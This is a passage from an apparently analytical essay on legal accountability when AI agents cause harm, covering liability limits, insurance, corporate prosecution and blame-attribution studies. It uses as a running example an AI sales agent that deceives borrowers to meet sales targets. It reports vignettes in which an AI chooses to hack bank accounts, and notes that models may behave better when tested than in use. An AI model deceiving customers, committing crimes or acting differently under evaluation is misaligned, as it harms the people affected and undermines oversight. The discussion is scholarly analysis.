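Shavell's model predicts that a company will take less care when it can leave more of the loss to others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested this on American industrial pollution. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. When the polluter was an insolvent subsidiary, some federal appeal courts made its parent company pay if the parent had controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the ability to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected these tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly operated the polluting site.

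The ruling gave parent companies more protection in some parts of the country but changed little in others, where courts already applied a narrow test. Akey and Appel used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare subsidiaries' plants in the two sets of areas before and after the ruling. They compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a parent's financial troubles or a fall in demand for one chemical should not have distorted the result.

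In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the other plants. These plants also did 15–17% less to reduce pollution through changes to their production process, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters. Investors also seem to have valued the protection, since shares in the parents with the most at stake gained about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

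This is good evidence that liability affects how much companies spend on safety, which is an assumption of the argument for an accountability gap. The relationship between a parent company and its subsidiary is also close to that between an owner and its AI entity. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. Regulators continued to police these plants, and parents still stood to lose what they had invested in them. The ruling narrowed parents' liability without abolishing it, so a rule that made an AI entity exclusively liable might have a larger effect. On the other hand, fear of bad publicity could do more to keep an AI company careful, because a fraud by an AI agent may make the news within days, while buried waste can go unnoticed for years. An increase of 5–9% is also modest, and most of these companies did not abandon pollution control when their legal risk fell.

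### A developer that ran out of money

Keeping developers liable works only if they can pay. According to Akey and Appel, the Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, which filed for bankruptcy, but recovered only a fraction. Character.AI, the chatbot company that a mother sued after her son's suicide, also filed for bankruptcy, in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a court-supervised sale of its assets.

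Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI owed more than $50 million and that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million. The bid set the minimum price for the auction. According to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026), the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. Two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology.

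The company's bankruptcy shows that a well-known developer with a widely used product can still be judgment-proof for a large harm. It is not evidence that lawsuits can ruin a lab, because the company blamed high development costs. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company share what is left with its other creditors. A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of most of the seller's debts, so a product can stay in use after the company responsible for it is gone.

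If the lab in the lender's case had $50 million, it could pay for five frauds of $10 million each. If a shared defect led to 1,000 such frauds, the lab could pay only half a cent per dollar of harm. Its incentive to spend on safety would be weak, because a defect that did $10 billion of harm would cost it no more than one that did $50 million. Rules that keep developers liable therefore need some way to ensure that developers can pay.

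### Compulsory insurance

Alexander and colleagues suggest requiring insurance as a safeguard if AI systems become liable for harm. Few AI entities would buy full cover voluntarily, for a reason Shavell identified. If an uninsured entity with $1 million causes a $10 million disaster, it loses $1 million and its victims bear the other $9 million. Nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would therefore go towards losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

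A legal requirement to buy insurance makes entities pay for the risks they create. A fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $1 million with the original model and $500,000 with the retrained one. An entity that could not earn enough to pay the premium would have to stop operating, which is the right result if its agent does more harm than good.

Whether insurance also encourages safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can verify that the lab has retrained the model, it can halve the premium. Retraining then saves $500,000, as it would under full liability. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and nobody gains by paying for the work. Compulsory insurance can then be worse than none. An uninsured entity with $7 million would retrain the model because this would save it $350,000 of its own money, but full cover would remove that incentive.

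Shavell thought insurers could easily verify that a company had installed safety equipment but would find it harder to judge how well it had trained its staff. AI agents seem to fall in between. An insurer could read a sample of the sales agent's conversations and test a copy of the model before setting a premium. But a model may behave better in a test than in use, and the lab may not want an insurer to examine how it trains its models. Shared defects are also a problem, because an insurer that covered the 1,000 lenders would itself need $10 billion.

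Shavell also thought that requiring a company to hold assets or insurance tends to be undesirable when its victims are its own customers. Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, so the company already has a reason to reduce the risk. This reasoning would not apply to the lender, whose customers did not know that its agent was lying.

### Minimum capital

A legislature could instead ban running an AI agent without a minimum amount of capital. Leibo and colleagues propose requiring each agent to have a "digital peculium", a registered fund or insurance policy that covers the damage it does. In Roman law, a peculium was property that an enslaved person managed and could trade with. It gave creditors a fund to claim from, but it also limited the owner's liability, usually to the value of the peculium. A modern version could also limit the owner's liability unless the law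 said otherwise.

When insurers cannot observe safety work, a capital requirement preserves the incentive to be careful better than insurance does, because the entity's own money stays at risk. But in Shavell's view, it also shuts out businesses that ought to operate. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage but cause only $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily have paid for the average harm and might have been careful. Shavell therefore found that the best requirement is lower than the harm a company could do.

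American company law has mostly moved away from minimum capital requirements. Shavell noted in 1986 that Delaware set no minimum and that Kentucky had abolished its requirement of $1,000. A requirement for AI entities would also have to stop owners from withdrawing the money later. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of an ordinary A-corp could do this.

Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a standard of 99.5%. Zucca warns that a rule like this can leave companies with almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. Suppose the lab's model has a 0.4% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm through a defect. That is rarer than one year in 200, so the rule might not require capital for it. Halving the risk would prevent an average of $20 million of harm a year. But if the lab held only $200 million, it couldn't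 lose more than that, so halving the risk would save it at most $400,000 a year. It could turn down a precaution that cost $1 million and still satisfy its regulator. Zucca would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

### Pooled liability

To deter splitting, Zucca proposes pooling the liability of all entities under common control. The lender's 100 small companies would then be liable for one another, and the victims of any one agent could claim against the full $10 million. The lender would gain nothing by splitting its business, and safety work would once again save it $500,000. Pooling suits AI entities better than higher capital requirements do, because it removes the benefit of splitting without keeping small businesses out.

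It is hard to decide who controls what. *Bestfoods* was a dispute about how much control makes a parent company liable, and an owner could spread small companies among relatives and associates. LoPucki's entities have no human controller. Pooling also doesn't help when a defect affects 1,000 unrelated lenders, because no one controls them all. For such defects, Zucca would make developers liable for the harm their models cause and require them to hold capital to pay for it.

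Extending liability in this way is an established remedy. Shavell explains that it reduces risk when the additional party has assets and can influence the company that does the harm. A lab can influence its model more than anyone else can. But Shavell also cites research suggesting that a party liable for others may hold less capital so that it has less to lose. A large lab could respond by licensing its models through a subsidiary with little money, and courts would then need to hold the lab liable as well.

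A public compensation fund would repay the lender's customers, but it would give the lab no more reason to retrain its model unless the lab's contributions rose with the risk it created. Safety regulation can require precautions before anyone is hurt, however little money a company has, but Weil doubts that regulators know enough about AI to choose the right precautions. Shavell's remaining remedy is criminal liability. People who have too little money to fear a damages award may still fear prison, so the threat can deter the managers who set an agent's sales target, though not the agent itself.

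## How prosecuting companies has affected individuals

Prison can deter the managers who set an AI agent's targets only if prosecutors charge them. A prosecutor who could convict the agent might not go on to charge the managers. No prosecutor has had that choice yet, but American prosecutors have for decades had a similar choice between charging a company and charging the people who work for it.

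Prosecutors seldom take a large company to trial. Usually they offer a deferred prosecution agreement, a settlement in which the company accepts conditions, normally including a fine, while prosecutors suspend the charges and later drop them. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors never file charges. *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* (Werle, 2019) traces the popularity of these settlements to the fate of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm convicted in 2002 over its part in the Enron scandal. The firm soon collapsed and thousands of people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court didn't overturn the conviction until 2005. By then the Department of Justice had told prosecutors to consider how a conviction would affect people who had no part in the crime.

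### How often individuals faced charges

*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) studied 306 of these agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees of the company in only 104 cases, or 34%. Of the 414 people charged, most were middle managers and 26 were chief executives.

Of the 414 people prosecuted, 266 pleaded guilty and another 42 were convicted at trial. Only 128 of those 308 people, or 42%, went to jail. Their sentences averaged 40 months, but the average for everyone convicted, including those who got probation, was 18 months. The 144 people who were fined paid an average of $382,000. About 15% of the prosecutions failed, a high rate for white-collar crime. Charges against 52 people collapsed before trial, and 11 people were acquitted. A prosecutor could reasonably conclude that settling with the company was less risky than prosecuting individuals.

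Garrett compares the company to a scapegoat that takes most of the blame while guilty individuals go free. But he thinks that prosecuting only individuals may be just as bad or worse, because sometimes only the company can pay an adequate fine, compensate the victims or change the way it works. He would allow deferred prosecution only for companies that help identify the people responsible, and would give prosecutors more time to bring complex cases.

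He later extended the count to 2018, in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2019).

| Period | Agreements with companies | Agreements where individuals faced charges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | 255 | 89 | 35% |
| 2001–2014 | 306 | 104 | 34% |
| 2001–2018 | 497 | 134 | 27% |
| 2017–2018 only | 47 | 15 | 32% |

The fall to 27% was largely due to one programme, in which many Swiss banks that had sheltered American taxpayers' money reported themselves in 2015 in return for lenient settlements. None of those settlements led to charges against individuals, partly because American courts had no jurisdiction over those individuals. The share was also low among public companies that pleaded guilty instead of settling. Between 2001 and 2018, prosecutors charged individuals at 48 of these 169 companies, or 28%. The use of settlements instead of guilty pleas therefore does not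 seem to explain why so few individuals faced charges.

More recent figures count companies and individuals separately. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) lists 83 settlements, guilty pleas and public decisions not to prosecute companies in 2023, 104 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. The Justice Department's Fraud Section charged 265 individuals in 2025 and brought 15 actions against companies, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*. Of those individuals, 194 faced charges of health care fraud, and many may have had no connection with the 15 companies, so the gap may not reflect a strong preference for charging individuals. These totals don't show whether Garrett's share has risen or fallen since 2018.

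### Why prosecutors might stop at the company

American law normally holds a company guilty because of an employee's crime, so a settlement with a company implies that someone there may be guilty too. The federal judge Jed Rakoff has asked why prosecutors who can prove that a manager committed the crime do not charge the manager. Werle answers that the evidence needed to settle with a company is often not enough to convict a person.

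Prosecutors rely heavily on companies to investigate themselves. A company under suspicion hires lawyers and accountants, who collect its documents, interview its staff and report to the government. The company pays them and can limit what they disclose. Investigators who want more work from such clients may overlook evidence without lying, and some have gone further. In 2014 New York's financial regulator fined PricewaterhouseCoopers $25 million for improperly altering a report on a Japanese bank at the bank's request.

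Even an honest investigation may not establish who made the decision, because several executives might have approved it, records may be missing and memories may be vague. This would make it hard to convict any one of them, but the company can still settle, because its liability may not depend on which executive was responsible. The prosecutor gets a large fine and publicity without risking a trial or an appeal, and the managers get an end to the investigation at the shareholders' expense. Werle describes this as a form of tacit collusion, in which each side has its own reasons to stop before anyone finds out who was guilty.

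Judges have little power to stop prosecutors from settling with a company without charging individuals. When the aerospace company Fokker Services agreed to settle charges of violating American sanctions, a trial judge refused to approve the agreement, partly because prosecutors had not charged any individuals. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2016, holding that prosecutors decide whom to charge.

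Individuals might go uncharged for other reasons. Some are abroad, and prosecutors may think it unfair to charge a junior employee when they cannot reach the people who gave the orders. Justice Department officials say they would have charged more people if they had had the evidence. Business groups argue that some companies settle even though no crime took place, because a long investigation could harm them more than a fine. If they are right, some of these cases had no guilty individual to charge. Garrett's figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

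Critics often contrast recent practice with the prosecutions that followed the American savings and loan crisis. Prosecutors charged more than 1,100 managers and executives of failed banks in the 1990s and obtained 839 convictions, according to Woll (2021). After the 2008 financial crisis, they charged very few senior bankers. The contrast fits the idea that prosecutors pursue individuals when there is no solvent company to settle with. But many of the earlier cases involved executives looting their own banks, which made the banks victims, and that kind of fraud also tends to leave clearer evidence of who gained.

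### When a fine has a ceiling

Letting managers go unpunished might do little harm if the fine on their company were large enough to make crime unprofitable. Werle gives an example where the fine would be too small. A bank's managers can make $500 million in profit by helping clients evade tax and launder drug money, and the government has a 10% chance of catching the bank. A fine of $5 billion would cancel out the profit, since 10% of $5 billion is $500 million. But the managers know that regulators believe a fine of $2 billion or more would cripple the bank and endanger the financial system. They therefore expect the bank to pay at most $2 billion if caught, or $200 million on average, which would leave it at least $300 million better off on average for breaking the law.

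If the fine is capped at $2 billion, the chance of catching the bank would have to rise to 25% to remove the profit. The threat of prison could also deter the managers, even if the bank has little to fear.

Werle's formal model has three players. The government announces how hard it will investigate and what penalties it will impose. The company then sets its manager's pay and decides how much to spend on detecting crime. The manager chooses how much effort to put into honest work, m, and illegal work, n, both of which bring in revenue. The company's expected profit is

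(1 − μ)(m + n) − ω − P(n) × σ × S

Here μ is the manager's share of revenue and ω is a fixed wage. P(n) is the probability that the illegal work results in a crime, σ is the chance that the government detects and punishes it, and S is the fine on the company. In most earlier models the government can raise S until crime is unprofitable. Werle adds a ceiling on S for companies that are too important to damage. The manager's wealth also limits any personal fine, so Werle concludes that prosecutors dealing with such companies must credibly threaten managers with prison or a similar penalty, such as a ban from the industry.

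A ceiling also makes companies less willing to identify guilty managers. Prosecutors normally encourage companies to do so by offering a lower fine to those that report their own crimes. In the example, a bank that keeps quiet would pay $200 million on average. It would save money by reporting itself only if its fine were then below $200 million, a discount of more than 90%. In the full model, the discount must be even bigger, because the cost of detecting crime and the penalties on the manager also count as costs to the company.

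Some large banks have behaved much as the model predicts. In 2012, HSBC paid $1.92 billion under an agreement with prosecutors over money laundering by Mexican drug cartels and others, and prosecutors charged none of its staff. Garrett (2020) notes in the full version of *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* that HSBC signed another agreement, over rigged currency trades, in January 2018, a month after the first ended. Standard Chartered settled a sanctions case in 2012, and two years later prosecutors reopened it to examine whether the bank had disclosed everything. The bank accepted a three-year extension of the agreement but paid nothing more. These are selected cases, and they do not show how many crimes the fines prevented.

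An AI agent's lack of money would usually limit how much it could be made to pay, as it does for Shavell's judgment-proof companies. A large lab might instead be protected by governments' reluctance to damage it. Werle says governments may be reluctant to damage defence contractors and companies that run unique infrastructure, and the same could become true of a lab if enough hospitals, banks and government departments depended on its models.

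The model gives a reason why fining a powerful company may not be enough, but it does not show that prosecutors would charge more managers if they could not charge companies.

### What if companies were immune?

We can't tell whether prosecuting companies has protected individuals without knowing how many people prosecutors would have charged if companies had been immune, and no such count exists. With no company to settle with, prosecutors might have charged individuals in half of Garrett's 306 cases, or in only a tenth because the companies would have had less reason to hand over evidence.

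Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman set out the economic case for holding both companies and individuals liable in 1997, and Arlen (2022) builds on it in *Countering Capture*. A company can usually investigate its own staff more cheaply than the government can, but if it has to pay for every crime it uncovers, it may prefer not to look. Arlen proposes making the penalty large enough that the company never profits from a crime, then reducing it for companies that report the crime and identify everyone involved. Prosecutors must also charge those people. This policy gives a company a reason to identify its guilty employees, and that reason would be much weaker if the company could not be held liable.

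Arlen expects that abolishing criminal liability for companies would mean fewer cases against individuals, even if individuals could still go to prison. Companies would then answer mainly to civil regulators, who can often meet their goals more cheaply by reforming a company than by pursuing the people in it. Regulators would also lose the evidence that prosecutors now get companies to provide. Arlen notes that the United States has settled criminal cases with more large companies than any other country, and appears to have punished more individuals for misconduct at such companies too. This does not fit the idea that cases against companies simply replace cases against individuals, but the United States may just enforce these laws more vigorously against everyone.

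Companies may not cooperate as much as this theory requires. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) finds that they rarely report themselves and that even record fines seldom affect their share prices. Coffee would keep company liability, because senior executives are hard to identify and prosecute without it, but would give leniency only for conduct that actually helps deter crime.

Garrett also worries that executives who negotiate cooperation with prosecutors may protect themselves by offering up their subordinates. Company liability could then lead to more charges against middle managers and fewer against the people above them. Garrett's data include few chief executives, which is consistent with this, but any company has many more middle managers than chief executives.

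Some economists doubt that it matters much whom the government punishes. Werle quotes a study by Wallace Mullin and Christopher Snyder, which finds that governments can typically deter crime most cheaply "by sanctioning the firm alone". A company that expects to pay for its employees' crimes has a reason to supervise them and to stop rewarding illegal profits. If that works, fewer charges against individuals need not create an accountability gap. Nuno Garoupa, whose model Werle adapts, prefers to fine individuals where they can afford to pay. The disagreement is partly about how well companies can control their staff, which probably varies a great deal between companies.

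*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) comes closer to a causal test, but it examines what companies did after settling, not whether prosecutors charged their staff. Like Akey and Appel's study of factories, it compares changes over time in different groups, in this case American public companies that settled criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. Companies that made deferred or non-prosecution agreements were less likely to face prosecution again, but more likely to break regulations later than companies that had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors chose which companies to offer agreements, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

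A direct test of whether prosecuting companies displaces prosecuting individuals would need a change that made companies easier or harder to prosecute for reasons unrelated to their employees' guilt. England's new rule on senior managers might be such a change. Since June 2026 it has exposed companies to prosecution for many more crimes, while the law on individuals has stayed much the same. If prosecutors start charging fewer managers for those crimes, but not fewer for crimes for which companies could already be prosecuted, that would be evidence of displacement.

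### The Yates memo

The Justice Department has tried to make company settlements lead to charges against individuals. In September 2015 Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors that a company could get credit for cooperating only if it handed over all relevant facts about the individuals involved. She also told them not to let a settlement with the company protect any individual from liability, except in extraordinary circumstances.

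A week later, General Motors agreed to forfeit $900 million in a case about defective ignition switches. The agreed facts described what particular employees had known about the defect, but prosecutors charged only the company. The investigation must have been nearly complete when Yates wrote the memo, so the case is not a fair test of the memo's effect. Garrett's figures up to 2018 are a better test, and he saw no noticeable rise in charges against individuals.

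In late 2018 Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, relaxed the policy to concentrate on people who had played significant roles. He said prosecutors had not always enforced it strictly, because doing so "would have impeded resolutions and wasted resources". This is some of the most direct evidence of displacement, since a senior official acknowledged that prosecutors had sometimes put settling with the company ahead of a full search for guilty individuals. It does not show that a full search would have led to many more convictions.

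The Justice Department later restored the emphasis on individuals. Garrett (2023), in *Cleaning Up the C-Suite*, told a Senate committee that many such policy changes had not sharply changed the outcomes of company cases. LexBlog reports that in May 2025 the department revised its policy again to offer clearer benefits to companies that report themselves and help with "prosecutions of the most culpable actors". According to Holland & Knight's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, officials say that holding individuals accountable is still a priority. As written, the policy is close to what Arlen recommends. Gibson Dunn thought it was too early to assess the effects because complicated investigations take years.

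### British companies that confessed

Britain introduced deferred prosecution agreements in 2014, with a judge supervising each one. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Deferred Prosecution Agreements* explains that they are open to organisations but never to individuals. The office, which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, has made thirteen. The latest, with Ultra Electronics in May 2026, was the first in five years, according to HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA*.

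The Serious Fraud Office has often charged individuals after settling with their employers, but it has usually lost. Its first four attempts all failed, as DLA Piper (2021) reports. The first concerned Sarclad, a company that had accepted charges over systematically using bribes to win contracts. In July 2019 a jury acquitted three men of conspiring to agree bribes for 27 of its overseas contracts, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Three individuals acquitted as SFO confirms DPA with Sarclad* (2019). Cases against employees of Tesco and Güralp Systems also failed. The fourth, against two former Serco executives, collapsed in 2021 because prosecutors made errors in disclosing evidence.

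In March 2023, the Serious Fraud Office won its first conviction of an individual for conduct related to a deferred prosecution agreement, nine years after these agreements began. The conviction came from a guilty plea rather than a trial, according to Mondaq's *SFO Secures First Conviction of an Individual for DPA-Related Conduct*. A week later, three former executives of the security company G4S were acquitted when prosecutors offered no evidence against them. In 2026, prosecutions of individuals "remain challenging", according to Brown and Smart's *The new enforcement playbook*.

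These prosecutors remained interested in individuals after settling with a company, but the company could admit to a crime that they were later unable to prove against anyone. Swift explains in *Güralp systems* how the agreements made this possible. Before 2014, prosecutors who wanted to charge a company alongside its managers first needed sufficient evidence, and the company saw that evidence before deciding how to plead. Now a company can settle before anyone has tested the case against its managers in court.

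It is hard to tell who has benefited. Some guilty managers may have escaped, but some companies may also have confessed to crimes that their managers did not commit, because a settlement was cheaper and safer than a trial. Juries have acquitted three individuals on essentially the facts that Güralp Systems admitted. After the company failed to pay what it owed under its agreement, a court ruled in January 2026 that the agreement was still in force, according to Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Bulletin* (2026). The office might now want to prosecute the company itself, but Red Lion Chambers' *The Evolving Landscape of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* questions whether it would have a reasonable prospect of conviction, given the acquittals.

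An AI agent's guilty plea would deserve even more suspicion than a company's. Directors who admit a crime on a company's behalf at least have to explain the fine to its shareholders. If the lender could decide how its agent pleaded, it might admit everything on the agent's behalf, lose $50,000 and hope that prosecutors would close the case.

### How far the comparison holds

A company can shield its managers from prosecution, and an AI system could shield its developer in the same way. But prosecutors like settling with companies largely because companies have money. An AI agent with $50,000 cannot pay a record fine or compensate many victims, but the lab that developed it might be able to do both. A prosecutor who wanted a big settlement would still pursue the lab or the lender. In this respect, AI agents are less likely to replace companies as targets of prosecution than companies are to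 replace their managers.

That protection is weaker in small cases, where nobody expects a large fine. Convicting an agent might then appeal to a busy prosecutor because it would be easy. Deleting one copy of a sales agent would put nobody out of work, whereas prosecutors hesitate to convict large companies partly because innocent employees could lose their jobs. Large companies can also call on powerful supporters. When the French bank BNP Paribas faced a heavy penalty over American sanctions, France's finance minister and president warned publicly of damage to the French economy.

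A case against an agent could also reveal less about the humans involved. To convict an American company, prosecutors normally have to show that some employee committed the crime, so they gather evidence about individuals. But they might convict the lender's agent from its records without interviewing anyone. Those records might still help prosecutors investigate the humans later. If the records included the managers' instructions and the analyst's decision to give the agent more customers, they would be much better evidence than an executive's memory of a meeting. That depends on the lender keeping the records and prosecutors having the power to demand them.

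The biggest difference between a company and an AI agent is that a company can dismiss a manager, withhold a bonus or give evidence to the police, and a large fine gives it reasons to do so. Punishing a company alone might therefore still deter its managers. An AI agent cannot dismiss its developer or cut anyone's pay. It might be able to give evidence, but the lab could retrain it and the lender could switch it off. Punishing the agent alone would deter the lab only if the lab had money or a reputation at stake, so the economic models that favour punishing only the company do not justify punishing only the AI.

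Reputation might provide some of that deterrence. Coffee notes that the damage to a public company's reputation often exceeds its fine. A sales agent has little reputation of its own, but news reports of its conviction would probably mention the lab's model, and other lenders might stop buying it. A lab that sold the same model under many brand names would have less to fear. Even at ordinary companies, shareholders are not a very reliable check. The largest can often replace a board, but Coffee explains that they hold shares in so many companies that one company's crimes hardly affect them. A lab that owned most of an A-corp would have more to lose than such an investor, and more power to prevent the harm.

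In some cases the lender's agent would be more like a junior employee than a company. The lender would probably run the internal investigation, and its managers could blame the agent, much as Garrett fears that executives may blame their subordinates. Velasquez's warning that people stop looking once they have someone to blame applies here too. But a junior employee can bargain for leniency by testifying against a superior, which gives the superior a reason to be careful. The agent would have no reason to make such a bargain unless its own goals gave it one.

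This matters only if a human at the lender or the lab has committed a crime. If the analyst has, a rule like Yates's could help. Under it, prosecutors would refuse to close the agent's case until the lender disclosed what its staff knew and who set the sales target. The American experience suggests that the rule would work only if prosecutors could not waive it, since they were willing to relax the original when it delayed a settlement.

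## Whom people blame when an AI system does harm

Jurors, customers and voters, like prosecutors, might let a company off lightly because an AI system seems to be at fault. Whether they would depends on whether people divide a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming the AI system means blaming someone else less. If they don't, they can blame the AI system and still blame its developer as much as before.

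Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describes a dispute from 2020 that could fit either account. Stanford Medical Center used an algorithm to allocate its early doses of Covid vaccine. Only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, while some administrators and remote workers were selected. The hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested, some chanting "Algorithm sucks" and some holding signs that read "We don't trust them". The residents seem to have blamed both the algorithm and the people who used it, but one protest cannot show whether the leaders would have faced more anger if they had made the list by hand.

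### Sharing out 100%

Joo tested this with vignettes, short stories that participants read and judge. In the first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as an AI system that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated on a seven-point scale how far the AI seemed to have a mind, for instance whether it could plan or feel emotions. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.81 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 2.95 points less for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not change measurably.

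The rule that shares must add up to 100% would produce a similar appearance of displacement even if nobody had become more lenient towards the company. Suppose a juror rates the lab's blame at 6 out of 7 and that of the lender's sales agent at 2. The lab's share of the total is 75%. If the juror then learns that the agent has a name and a personality, and raises the agent's rating to 4, the lab's share falls to 60%, even though its rating is still 6.

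In Joo's second study, 163 participants separately rated how much they blamed each party, from 1 to 7. Some read about an ordinary AI program, and others read about one with a man's name, a dog, a liking for hiking and a favourite film. The second group blamed the AI about two-thirds of a point more, but did not blame the company less. Their ratings of the other parties were slightly higher, though the difference could have been due to chance.

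The third study went back to having participants divide 100% of the blame among the parties, and the company's share fell again when the AI was called Tony and played the guitar. This evidence is weak because only 101 people took part and the result just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045) on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. On the more common two-tailed test, p would be about 0.09. The company also still received more blame than the AI. Joo suggests that participants who rated each party separately may have found it harder to tell the parties' roles apart, and advises caution because the results depend so much on how the question was asked. A simpler explanation seems to be that when shares must total 100%, giving more blame to the AI leaves less for the other parties.

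Both ways of asking are valid because each resembles a different real decision. A jury that divides fault works with a fixed total, and under several-only liability, a company assigned a smaller share pays less. Separate ratings are the better guide to decisions that don't involve dividing blame, such as whether a customer leaves or a regulator investigates. In Joo's study, those ratings showed no displacement.

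*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. The less the human had to do with the harm, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives, whether they rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them.

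### When the AI system chooses to break the law

In the lender's case, managers asked for more sales and the agent chose to lie. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested a similar story. A man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In other versions, Brown tells it to hack the bank, or the AI system decides for itself that it wants money. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so the AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants separately rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

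| What happened | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI told a human to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 26 | 94 |

When the AI system chose the crime, people blamed it more than its user, but they judged it less harshly than a human who made the same choice (74 versus 94). The user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI system chose to hack. This does not necessarily mean that blame shifted from the user to the AI system, because a user who asks for money has done much less wrong than one who orders a bank robbery. The lender's managers fall between these two users, since they did not order the lies but never checked for them.

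In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors, and a malicious user ordered the hack. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised. Participants who read this second version rated the developer and the AI system as causes of the losses to about the same degree, but blamed the AI system more. They gave the user a much smaller causal role than people who had read the story without a developer did, but gave the AI system about the same one. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding another human to a story changes how people judge the other humans in it, but not how they judge the AI.

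That comparison shows how learning about the developer changes people's ratings of the AI system. Displacement would be the reverse, with blame for the AI system reducing blame for the developer. Comparing the two versions of the developer story comes closer to testing this. The AI system received more blame, and the user less, when the AI system had chosen to hack than when the user had ordered it to. If blame for the AI system came at the developer's expense, the developer's rating should have fallen, but it did not change significantly. The test is imperfect because the developer's misconduct also differed between the versions. Participants also read in both versions that the developer had done something wrong, whereas in a real case the lab's lawyers would dispute this.

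One result suggests that when each party's blame is rated separately, a person's rating can fall even though the person has done nothing different. Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. The user made the same innocent request as before, yet the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. The earlier rating came from a different experiment, so the groups of participants may have differed in other ways. A lender that ran its sales through a chain of separately named agents might also be blamed less.

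Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found a clearer trade-off. They gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and did not blame machines more than humans. In the last of the three studies, blaming one also reduced blame for the other, which is evidence that blame can behave somewhat like a fixed sum. A developer, by contrast, is accused of building the machine that behaved badly, so evidence of the machine's bad behaviour is part of the case against the developer. Someone who concludes that the sales agent lied to thousands of borrowers may well ask who trained it.

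### When a person works alongside the AI system

People sometimes shift blame from the AI system onto an employee. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people about a two-member team that handles loan applications. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but doesn't identify which member made it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, and assigned a human 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was a human colleague. In the experiment with the largest difference, the human received about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 with a human one.

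Participants did this even when they imagined themselves as the human, although they had no reason to think the mistake was theirs. They did so partly because they saw the AI system as less free to act on its own. How much of a mind they thought it had did not explain the difference, which fits poorly with Joo's findings.

These results appear to contradict Carro and Lagnado's, but the two studies used different stories. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI system had decided by itself to commit the crime. Nyilasy and colleagues left open who had made the mistake, and people seem to have assumed that the AI system was doing what it was told. The way a company describes an incident could therefore affect whether people blame the AI system ("the agent decided to lie") or an employee ("a member of staff was working with our AI tools").

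The slider had only two ends, so participants could not blame the bank or the company that supplied the AI system. The experiments therefore cannot show whether either company was blamed less when the employee was blamed more. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control* describes surveys about self-driving cars which suggest that a manufacturer can benefit in this way. After a crash, people condemned the human in the car more if the car had a manual mode, and they held the manufacturer less liable, although still more liable than the human. If this applies to AI agents, the lender could reduce its own blame by giving a junior employee an override button, even one that nobody could realistically use in time, and neither the lender nor the lab would need to blame the AI system.

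### Jurors and the AI system's share

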